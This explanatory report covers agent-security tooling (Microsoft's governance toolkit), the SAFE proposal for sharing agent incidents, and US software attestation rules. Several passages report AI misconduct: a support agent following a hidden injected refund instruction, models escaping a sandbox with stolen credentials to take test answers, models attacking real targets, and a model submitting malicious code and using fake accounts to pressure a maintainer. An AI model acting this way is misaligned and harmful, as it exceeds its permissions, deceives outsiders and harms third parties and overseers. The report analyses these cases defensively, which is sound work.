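A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. Because $40 is within the limit, the engine allows the call, and the tool refunds the customer.

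The next message contains a hidden instruction to refund $5,000, which the model follows. The engine blocks the refund call because the amount is over $500. It checks only the tool and its inputs, so the wording of the message doesn't affect the result. The agent receives a refusal with a reason and can then pass the case to a member of staff.

A third customer wants $320 back for a faulty television. The engine holds the refund until a supervisor approves or rejects it. If the supervisor doesn't answer in time, the toolkit refuses the refund. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* recommends explicit approval for financial actions, but it also lists a remaining risk that approvers will make unsafe decisions under time pressure. A supervisor who receives 300 such requests a day will probably approve most of them without much thought.

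The engine cannot use any of these rules to check whether the kettle was really broken. If the agent misreads the returns policy and pays $40 each to 200 customers who were owed nothing, the engine allows every payment and the shop loses $8,000. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* confirms that the toolkit does not connect actions that are harmless individually. Microsoft later added daily budgets for each agent, mainly to control what agents spend on paid services and computing, so the shop would probably have to keep its own running total of refunds.

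The log would show 200 allowed refunds. According to its limitations page, the toolkit does not check what happened in the outside world, although Microsoft advertises in one post that the logs record the "execution outcome". If the payment company accepted a refund request and then failed to send the money, the log would look the same as if the money had been sent.

### If nobody loads a policy

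If the developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load the file of rules, the documented default is to allow every action. The $40 refund goes through as before, but the $320 refund now goes through without a supervisor seeing it, and the $5,000 refund goes through too. According to the limitations page, the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed".

By contrast, the toolkit denies a call if the engine hits an error while evaluating it. Someone would soon notice such an error because it would stop the shop's refunds, whereas a missing file might go unnoticed until an accountant looked at the payments.

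Microsoft recommends "strict mode" for real deployments, which blocks anything that no rule permits. It also supplies a command to check which policies are loaded, and one of its sample policies denies by default. These help only developers who know that the toolkit is permissive by default. Gatekeeper, the Kubernetes add-on, has the same weakness when newly installed. The permissive default probably keeps newcomers' agents working, but it is at odds with Microsoft's advice to developers in the launch announcement to make security "the default, not an add-on".

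### Speed

Microsoft's headline figure is that 99% of policy checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. This includes only the time spent evaluating the rules.

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) breaks the delay down. The company ran most tests 1,000 times on a Windows computer, inside a single program with no network involved:

| What the action passed through | Median delay | 99th percentile |
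|---|---|---|
| Policy rules only | 0.009 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Policy rules, trust check, ring check and audit log | 0.07 ms | 0.42 ms |

The audit log accounts for about two-thirds of the median delay when everything is switched on. According to the limitations page, the full overhead for a single agent in a single program is 0.1 milliseconds, but the slowest calls in the benchmark exceeded that when logging was on.

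Messages between agents on different machines take much longer. Microsoft expects each one to take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for checking signatures and crossing the network. That is still short compared with a call to a language model, which typically takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave the toolkit out. Human approval is far slower, and the shop's customer with the television may wait half an hour for it.

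### The 26.67% and 0% figures

Microsoft also compared the toolkit with the common practice of telling a model to follow the rules. Its internal test used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, which the team matched to the risks on OWASP's agentic list. Each risk had four or five adversarial prompts on average.

Microsoft reports that 26.67% of adversarial scenarios succeeded with written instructions alone, which corresponds to 12 of the 45. The project's README gives a violation rate of 0.00% with the toolkit.

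The first figure is plausible and useful. The sample is small, but the result agrees with wider evidence that a model's refusals are not a dependable control. The 0% figure is harder to interpret. A policy engine reliably blocks whatever its rules forbid, so the result depends on whether the rules covered the 45 prompts. If the same team wrote the rules and the prompts, a perfect score is not surprising. If a company's rules miss a dangerous action, the engine would let it through every time.

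The number of prompts also limits what the test can show. Even if the 45 had been a random sample of real attacks, no successes in 45 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 6%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/45} \approx 0.064$$

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Attackers don't choose at random, so the real risk could be higher.

The two rates also don't show how many of the 15 valid requests still worked with the toolkit on. An engine that blocked everything would also score 0%. An agent that refuses valid refunds is a nuisance for the shop, and somebody would quickly loosen the rules to fix it.

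### Two OWASP lists, two results

At launch Microsoft called the toolkit the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agentic applications. Within weeks, the project also published an assessment against a different OWASP list, which covers applications that use language models in general, whether or not they act as agents. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) reached a much less flattering result:

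| OWASP list | Microsoft's result | Evidence Microsoft required |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic applications | All ten risks addressed | The toolkit has a relevant feature |
| LLM applications | None fully mitigated, nine partly covered, one out of scope | The feature actually enforces something and stands up to adversarial testing |

The risk outside the toolkit's scope is theft of the model itself, which is reasonable because the toolkit doesn't host models.

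The two results are compatible because the lists name different risks and the project judged them by different standards. For the LLM list, it scanned the code twice independently, cited the lines behind each protection, and then tried to bypass those protections. The project acknowledges in the assessment that the same method would probably find comparable gaps in its claim about the agentic list. "Addresses all ten risks" therefore means only that the toolkit contains something relevant to each risk, though most readers would take it to mean much more.

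The most common gap was detection without enforcement, which affected six of the ten risks. The toolkit contained working detectors that nobody had connected to the part that blocks actions. For example, most framework adapters never called its prompt-injection detector. Another module tracked how much text an agent was processing and issued warnings, but never stopped an agent that exceeded its limit. The check that ran after each action could report odd behaviour but always let the agent continue. No detector could trigger the kill switch, so a person had to type a command to activate it.

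By default, the log stored the complete inputs of every tool call, including any passwords or personal data in them. The assessment treats this as a priority because the log is always on, so a company that installs the toolkit to protect customers' data could end up storing a second copy of that data.

Other controls did block actions. The engine enforced lists of permitted tools, limits on the number of calls and requirements for human approval, all of which the refund example relies on. The adapter for Microsoft's agent framework could also stop an agent that the toolkit had identified as rogue, but adapters for other companies' frameworks could not. The separation between detection and enforcement was partly deliberate, because Microsoft wants operators to decide what to enforce. But an operator who reads that the toolkit detects prompt injection will reasonably assume that it also acts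 on what it detects.

Microsoft deserves some credit for this assessment, since few suppliers publish line-by-line evidence that their product falls short. Microsoft also states on the page that it is an internal document, not an audit. However, the assessment was already out of date when Microsoft published it in April. It covers version 1.1.0, but Microsoft (2026) had benchmarked version 2.1.0 in March. It also uses OWASP's 2023 categories, with brief notes on the two risks that OWASP added in 2025.

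### What later releases changed

Microsoft has released new versions every few weeks, and several relate to these gaps. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, version 3.3.0, from late April, let operators apply rules at four points: before input reaches the model, before and after a tool runs, and before output leaves. Version 3.6.0, from May, improved the detection of personal data in MCP calls and included 319 fixes. Version 4.0.0, from June, removed passwords and keys from more places and blocked ways to bypass the authorisation checks.

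According to the release notes for version 3.6.0, the toolkit's privilege rings now enforce real boundaries but were "previously stubs", meaning placeholders for unfinished code. Yet according to a post on Microsoft's engineering blog on 9 April, an agent in ring 2 would be blocked if it attempted a ring 1 operation. The self-assessment also listed the rings among the toolkit's strongest protections. Anyone who deployed the toolkit in April and relied on that description had less protection than they thought, and would have learned this only from the May release notes.

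The self-assessment recommended one piece of work that would connect most of the idle detectors at once. The release notes up to version 4.1.0, from 9 June, don't mention it. The notes are summaries, so developers may have connected some detectors without listing the change, but users would need to test their own version to be sure.

Microsoft has also begun to address harmful sequences of actions. Since version 3.5.0, from May, an agent can declare its plan in advance, and the toolkit compares each action with the plan that a person or program approved. If the agent departs from the plan, the operator can have the toolkit block the action, log it, or apply a "soft block", which lets the action proceed but lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert. Siddique's sample code uses a soft block for an agent that can transfer money, which is an odd choice to copy because transfers outside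 the plan would still go through.

According to an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, an independent team also examined the toolkit's code and published 15 ways around its controls, though it called the architecture sound on paper. Rubinlake advises users to assume that these findings apply until they have checked their own version. Both the findings and the self-assessment suggest that the design is reasonable but the implementation doesn't yet match it.

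### What research shows about rules for agents

Research on similar systems provides better evidence on the general approach. None of the studies below tested Microsoft's toolkit. They are independent of Microsoft, but each team tested its own system.

Two of them used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as paying bills and managing email, and 629 security tests that combine tasks with prompt injections. It records whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent finishes the user's task.

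Progent, which Shi and colleagues presented in 2025, is the closest to Microsoft's design. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive, and a program checks every call against the rules. In the first version of the paper, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from about 41% to about 2%, and in a revised version the rate fell to 0%. Agents still completed roughly as many tasks as before. This is good evidence that simple rules can stop most attacks in a benchmark if someone writes rules that fit the task.

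CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, changes the agent itself (Debenedetti et al., 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model processes untrusted text, such as emails, but can't use any tools. CaMeL runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so its rules can take the source into account.

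Knowing those origins would help the shop, because Microsoft's engine can check that a refund is for $40 but can't detect that the agent copied the destination account from a stranger's email. A rule in CaMeL could block the payment for that reason. CaMeL could also let an agent read a customer database but prevent it from sending the contents to a public chat channel, a leak that Microsoft gives as an example of what its toolkit would miss.

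CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and it used nearly three times as much text from the model. The proof holds only if the rules are right, and it doesn't cover attacks that only change the wording of an answer, such as a misleading summary of an email.

Who writes the rules matters as much as how the engine works. In a paper for a 2026 software engineering conference, Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented AgentSpec, a rule language for agents. Their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code. They then had a language model write rules for agents doing physical tasks in a simulation. Those rules were seldom wrong when they flagged something, but they caught only about 71% of the hazards. A model can therefore help an operator write a first draft of the rules.

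ToolSafe's guardrails judge each step with a trained model instead of fixed rules. They also give the agent feedback so that it can try something safer, which may explain why agents completed more of their ordinary tasks with them. A model can handle cases that the rules don't cover, but it can also make mistakes. An operator can use fixed rules for payments and deletions and a model for everything else.

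In a benchmark, researchers know which actions each task needs, so they can write tight rules. A real support agent gets requests that nobody anticipated. Its operator has to choose between rules that block some legitimate work and rules that let some mistakes through, and revise them whenever the agent gets a new tool. Published success rates therefore probably overstate what an average company would achieve.

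### Who runs the project

The MIT licence allows users to continue with their own copy of the toolkit if Microsoft loses interest. Microsoft says the core parts run offline and need no Microsoft cloud service. A smaller group controls the official version, because Microsoft gives the project's maintainers the authority to accept changes. Rubinlake found that one maintainer had contributed most of the work, so the project would lose much of its knowledge if that person left. Rubinlake also counted 265 open issues.

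The software is still a public preview, and Microsoft's *Agent Governance* warns that its interfaces may change before general release. They already changed when version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five. Within two months of the launch, operators who had built on the earlier packages had to plan for a migration. Companies that adopt the toolkit now have to keep up with the changes, while those that wait for a stable version will go without the controls until then.

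Evidence of production use is thin. Rubinlake counted roughly 6,180 GitHub stars, which are only bookmarks, and found no cited production deployments. The nearest thing to one appeared in June, when Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for stating which controls apply at five points: input, model, stored state, tool use and output. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) names KPMG and Zscaler as customers and nine companies as partners. An IBM executive says in the announcement that his firm has built agents for clients with the specification, but he doesn't name a client or give any results. He works in the part of IBM's consulting business that specialises in Microsoft products.

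Microsoft compares the specification to MCP and hopes other frameworks will adopt it. A shared format would let a security team keep its rules when it changes frameworks. But MCP became a standard because adopting it made products compatible with each other, and the specification, like most security controls, doesn't offer that incentive.

Microsoft promised to move the toolkit to a foundation but does not appear to have done so. At launch, it said agent governance was too important for any single vendor to control. A week later, it named the "AI and Data Foundation (AAIF)" as a possible home, a name that seems to mix up two Linux Foundation bodies, LF AI & Data and the Agentic AI Foundation. According to Rubinlake's review, written after the June release, the move was still to come. On 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation took in projects from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba,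 according to Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, and Microsoft's toolkit was not among them.

A delay of several months is not unusual. Google kept Kubernetes for about a year before giving it to CNCF, and Anthropic kept MCP for thirteen months. By then, rivals were already adopting both projects and had a reason to want a neutral owner. Few of Microsoft's competitors depend on the toolkit yet, so they have little reason to press for a transfer.

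## The SAFE proposal for sharing agent incidents

SAFE, the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, is meant to help companies learn from each other's agent incidents. The log in Microsoft's toolkit can help a company find out what its own agent did wrong, but another company with the same model and the same weak setting learns nothing from it unless the first company shares what it found.

### How the alliance formed

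On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the models used stolen credentials and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers. Mboizi (2026) adds in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* that Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's security team contacted them.

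Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 actions, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the blocked analysis as the reason. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since every additional AI model creates demand for its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. The US government was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models at the time, and Nvidia used its launch statement to ask policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

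Press reports differ on the number of founding members, from about two dozen to nearly 40. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon, Microsoft, Visa, Mistral and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack reached the systems of a real security company. By the time the alliance published the SAFE draft on 4 August, two leading developers had admitted to similar failures within a fortnight. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation issued the draft as a request for comments, which means anyone may criticise it or propose changes.

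### Who stayed out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join. SAFE therefore lacks the two companies whose tests prompted it.

The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company stayed out because of concern about the weaponisation of open-weight models. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) found it unclear, the day after the launch, why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were absent. The Stack's explanation fits Amodei's wider argument that a developer can't recall or update a model's weights after releasing them. It doesn't explain the absence of OpenAI and Google, since both had just signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. Meta also signed the letter and is also missing from Nvidia's membership list.

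The absent companies share safety information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes developers voluntarily briefing government agencies on new capabilities and threats. This may reduce the companies' need for SAFE, but it doesn't help a bank or hospital that runs agents and isn't a member of the forum.

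SAFE's rules would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, so a company could report to it without changing how it releases models. But the company would have to work with an alliance that campaigns for open models. If SAFE became a separate body, Anthropic would have one less reason not to take part.

### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report: an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, an AI system breaches confidential information, or an agent keeps probing a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that it lacks permission. Members would also report certain near misses.

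Under the draft, "believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but the incident must still be reported. Developers often test agents against imitation companies and websites, and an agent that has strayed onto the real internet may treat a real company as part of the test, which does not reduce the damage to that company.

After an incident, members would preserve the prompts, the agent's tool calls, its permissions and credentials, any human approvals, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a complete timeline. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano compares the harness, which handles everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Such recording appears practical on a large scale. Uber's monitoring software reconstructs what agents did, and why, in more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity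 Transparency*.

TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that such a list also determines which events count as incidents, because an event that leaves none of the listed evidence may go unnoticed. A company that keeps no logs would have little to report. The evidence is also sensitive. A file of working passwords would attract thieves, so a careful company would record which credential the agent used and then cancel it.

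The deadlines, drawn from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, are:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

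The third deadline is realistic because listed companies in the United States already have four business days to tell investors about a cyber incident once they judge it material. The 30-day reporting deadline is the weak one because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company's lawyers could find a legal constraint in almost any serious incident.

Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", able to follow the work but not direct it. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties would also "retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*. Together, these provisions may discourage reporting, because a regulator who learns as an observer that a company broke the law could still open a case. Before submitting anything, members will want to know exactly what observers can read.

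### From incidents to controls

When someone reports an ordinary software flaw, it normally gets a public identifier and the maker issues a patch. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that this process doesn't work for an agent that finds and uses access it should not have had, because there may be nothing to patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

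SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls. For agents that reach real systems by accident, Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists the draft's examples:

- block all outgoing network connections unless a rule permits them
- keep a list of the only targets an agent may touch
- have someone independent check the isolation
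- monitor actions as they happen
- stop the agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain

Where appropriate, SAFE could also publish these controls as reusable tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies. After an incident like Anthropic's, it might publish a short test that tries to contact an outside address from inside the test environment and cancels the exercise if it succeeds. Every laboratory could run this test before every evaluation. An operator could load a published policy into a policy engine instead of writing some of the rules itself, as users of Microsoft's toolkit have to do.

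Someone would have to maintain the exchange. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC told reporters that the alliance's whole model was "a little bit fraught" because open-source projects depend largely on volunteers, whose contributions are hard for outsiders to validate. A mistaken rule from a trusted exchange would reach many companies at once.

SAFE doesn't do any of this yet. In September the alliance's website still listed it as a request for comments, and as of early December 2026 the alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version or begun taking reports.

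### The draft applied to a British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber exercise in July 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, much as the accounts around Jia Tan had worn down the maintainer of xz. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no harm resulted.

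It is surprisingly hard to fit this to the draft's criteria:

| Criterion | Does the test meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or exploitation of, another party's system | Arguable. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, though not malicious code from a false identity. |
| Breach of confidential information | Apparently not |
| Continued probing after the operator suspects it is unauthorised | Only if staff had suspicions and let the test continue |
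| Near miss | Very probably |

The criteria describe break-ins, but the model mainly tried to deceive a person into letting its code in. A final version of SAFE could cover such cases by also listing attempts to manipulate outsiders.

Suppose the institute's staff recognised the problem on Monday 20 July and the deadlines ran from that day. They would have told the maintainer immediately. The 72-hour rule would have applied only if customer data had been exposed. A confidential report to SAFE would have been due by Friday 24 July, a preliminary public account by 19 August, and an update on repairs by 18 October.

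The institute did something close to this without SAFE. It reported in early August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had targeted real people and organisations, and it published its detailed investigation in October. Anthropic published its own assessment, also in October. SAFE would mainly have added an early confidential report and a common format.

This incident also supports what the draft says about simulated environments. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. A rule that excused agents for thinking they were in a simulation would have excused this one on the mistaken assumption that this belief led to the attack.

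A list of permitted targets would probably have prevented the submission if the institute had given the model an imitation project to attack. SAFE's review would also cover whether a partner, such as an outside evaluator, had invalidated controls that others assumed were in place. That question is relevant here because one organisation supplied the model and another ran it with the safeguards off.

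But probably no one would have had to file the report. Anthropic is not a member of the alliance, and the institute is part of the British government, which would be an observer under the draft.

### The aviation comparison

SAFE's supporters cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

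The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The programme has since received more than 2 million reports, according to PaperNotes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of research on reporting schemes.

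A pilot who strays into restricted airspace, for example, can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the pilot's name and returns the identifying part of the form as proof of filing. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent and the pilot has had no such finding in the past five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. TinyFish calls this "codified immunity from enforcement action", which overstates the protection, since the pilot can still have a violation on record.

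A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings, and the board can subpoena evidence. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone, and US law bars its reports from damages suits.

The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing flight accidents, but that is the NTSB's job. Boitano's flight recorder analogy also fits the NTSB better than ASRS. Airlines carry recorders because the FAA requires them to, while ASRS relies mainly on voluntary reports.

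| | ASRS | Accident investigation | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals who choose to | Operators, by law | Organisations that join |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which does not regulate aviation | The NTSB, which cannot punish | A neutral exchange that does not exist yet |
| Main evidence | A written account | Wreckage, recorders, interviews | Prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials |
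| Legal protection | Waiver of some penalties | Board's reports barred from damages suits | None |

SAFE thus relies on organisations to volunteer evidence nearly as detailed as an accident investigator's, and gives them no protection in return. TinyFish points out that a claimant's lawyer could demand the same records in a lawsuit. Those records would often exist anyway, but a frank, confidential report on what the company did wrong would be new and very useful to the claimant.

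Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or direct aircraft in the United States, while only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. If a report described an unreleased model that found several zero-day flaws, readers would work out who wrote it fairly quickly, even with the name removed.

Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams share a lot of information, but most of it is about outside attackers. A bank loses little by sharing the address of a server that attacked it, but could lose more by reporting that its own agent broke into a supplier.

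The July disclosures are the best evidence for Soriano's view, since OpenAI and Anthropic went public without any safe harbour. However, OpenAI's victim already knew about the intrusion, so it would have been difficult for OpenAI to stay silent. Near misses that no outsider noticed are easier to keep quiet, and Krell considers reports of these the most valuable.

ASRS also has FAA funding, and experienced pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports. The Linux Foundation's announcement of SAFE doesn't mention staff or funding.

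### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. By these definitions, SAFE is information sharing, though it also sets deadlines, a feature of incident reporting.

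Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

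SB 53 applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether or not they support the alliance, but it covers very few events. An incident counts if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. So does a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

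The British test would not have qualified under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic. The Hugging Face intrusion is a closer case. OpenAI's models did escape their sandbox, but lawyers could argue about whether they deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe. SAFE's draft clearly covers the intrusion. It also invites deployers to join, whereas SB 53 doesn't apply to a shop or hospital that deploys someone else's model.

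| | SAFE draft | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches unwilling companies | No | Yes, if they develop the largest models |
| Covers intrusions without injury | Yes | Rarely |
| Covers near misses | Some | Only some cases of deception |
| Penalty for silence | None in law | Up to $1 million for large developers |

The two would therefore work better together than either would alone, as research on other industries also suggests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. According to PaperNotes' summary, regulators typically run mandatory systems aimed at accountability, while other agencies run non-punitive ones aimed at learning, and AI may need several systems with one purpose each. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different occupations.

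Voluntary reports also can't show how common incidents are. If SAFE received 50 reports one year and 100 the next, agents might have become more dangerous, or companies might have become more honest about incidents. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that people trust aviation because the government counts accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. A similar figure for agents would require counting their working hours or actions as well as their failures.

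Companies may soon have to describe the same incident in several formats. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a common reporting framework. *When it comes to AI incidents* reports that the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering it as a basis for their own work, but warns that it lacks information the security community needs. SAFE's evidence list could supply some of that information. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act adds separate reporting duties for software makers.

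John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. SAFE might weaken the case for a law if politicians took its existence as proof that companies were already reporting, but legislators might equally use it to learn which incidents SB 53 misses. Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, wants the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope, which SAFE leaves to existing law.

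### Nvidia's role

Nvidia assembled the alliance, announced it and helped write its first proposal. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" for one company to have so much control over a security consortium. His colleague Alan Shimel had argued at the launch that the whole project needed a neutral home.

The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after its launch. The foundation promised neutral governance, and the SAFE draft already stated that no vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. Vaughan-Nichols was satisfied and asked only why Nvidia had not done this from the start. Nvidia handed over its project much faster than Google did with Kubernetes or Anthropic with MCP.

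The move addresses the complaint about ownership better than the complaint about interests. Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike all sell products for securing AI systems, and they helped write the rules for an exchange that would recommend such controls. The alliance also invites members to help shape guidance for regulators, and it opposes blanket restrictions on open models in its founding statement. If SAFE received a report that an open-weight model had caused a serious breach, its analysts would be investigating a technology that their parent organisation exists to promote. The draft calls for independent governance representing the whole AI ecosystem, and the alliance could start by separating the people who investigate incidents from those who lobby.

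## US federal purchasing rules for software and AI

SAFE can't make a company join, but the US government has more leverage over its suppliers because it spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology and can refuse to buy from companies that reject its terms. It has used that leverage once, through a requirement meant to change how vendors develop software. The requirement took three years to reach vendors and applied for about 19 months before a two-page memo ended it.

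### From an executive order to a signed form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, five months after investigators discovered the SolarWinds attack. An executive order binds federal agencies but not private companies, so this one used agencies' purchasing to influence software suppliers. It directed NIST to describe good development practices, and it directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, to make agencies require those practices from their suppliers.

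NIST published version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022. It has 19 practices in four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST drew on existing guides, including several by OWASP volunteers. Each practice describes a result, and the developer chooses the tool. For example, a company has to give customers a way to verify that a release is genuine, and it could use Sigstore or a commercial signing service to do so.

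The framework was voluntary until OMB issued memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, agencies then had to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed NIST's guidance. The memo covered almost all software, including firmware and cloud services. A second memo, M-23-16, clarified that the producer of the finished product had to provide the statement. OMB and CISA released a standard form in March 2024, with deadlines in June 2024 for critical software and September 2024 for the rest.

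The vendor's chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, signed four statements:

| What the vendor stated | What that involved |
|---|---|
| It builds software in secure environments | Separate environments, multi-factor login, encrypted credentials, monitoring |
| It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source-code supply chain trustworthy | Automated tools, or something comparable, for its own code and other people's components |
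| It keeps provenance for its code and components as far as feasible | Records of where each part came from |
| It checks for vulnerabilities before release and afterwards | Scanning, a policy for fixing flaws, a channel for outsiders to report them |

The form exempted open-source software that agencies obtained directly and free of charge, and the makers of components inside a product didn't have to sign anything. A company that sold a product containing LiteLLM would have attested to its own care in handling that component. This put the paperwork on the company earning the money, but a "good-faith effort" is a hard standard to fail. A vendor that scanned its components every night could have signed honestly and still installed the malicious LiteLLM release in March 2026, because PyPI removed the release within hours and it could have come and gone between scans.

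### How agencies checked the form

Agencies mostly did not verify vendors' claims about their own practices. An agency collected the vendor's form and could ask for supporting documents. A vendor could choose to submit an assessment by a government-approved outside assessor instead of vouching for itself. If a vendor couldn't confirm a practice, it had to supply a plan for closing the gap, and the agency needed an extension from OMB to keep using the product.

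The main deterrent was legal liability. Knowingly making a false statement to the government is a crime, and the False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages from a contractor that lied to get paid. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under that act about security flaws in systems it had sold to agencies. The sales predated the form, so the government could evidently pursue such a case without it, although a signed statement would have made the claim easier to prove.

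In January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of the forms against evidence and publish the results. President Trump cancelled that part of the order in June. Inside Government Contracts explains that the attestation requirement survived because it rested on the 2021 order, which Trump had left in place.

No public study appears to have compared vendors' practices before and after the deadlines. Such a study would be difficult now because the forms record what companies said about themselves, and many vendors had two years' warning, so any improvement would have been gradual. Maven Central's signing rule is much easier to evaluate because anyone can count the signatures. OMB could have produced similar evidence by inspecting a random sample of vendors in 2022 and again in 2025.

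### Why OMB withdrew it

On 23 January 2026, OMB director Russell Vought rescinded both memos in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also wrote that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks and failed to account for insecure hardware.

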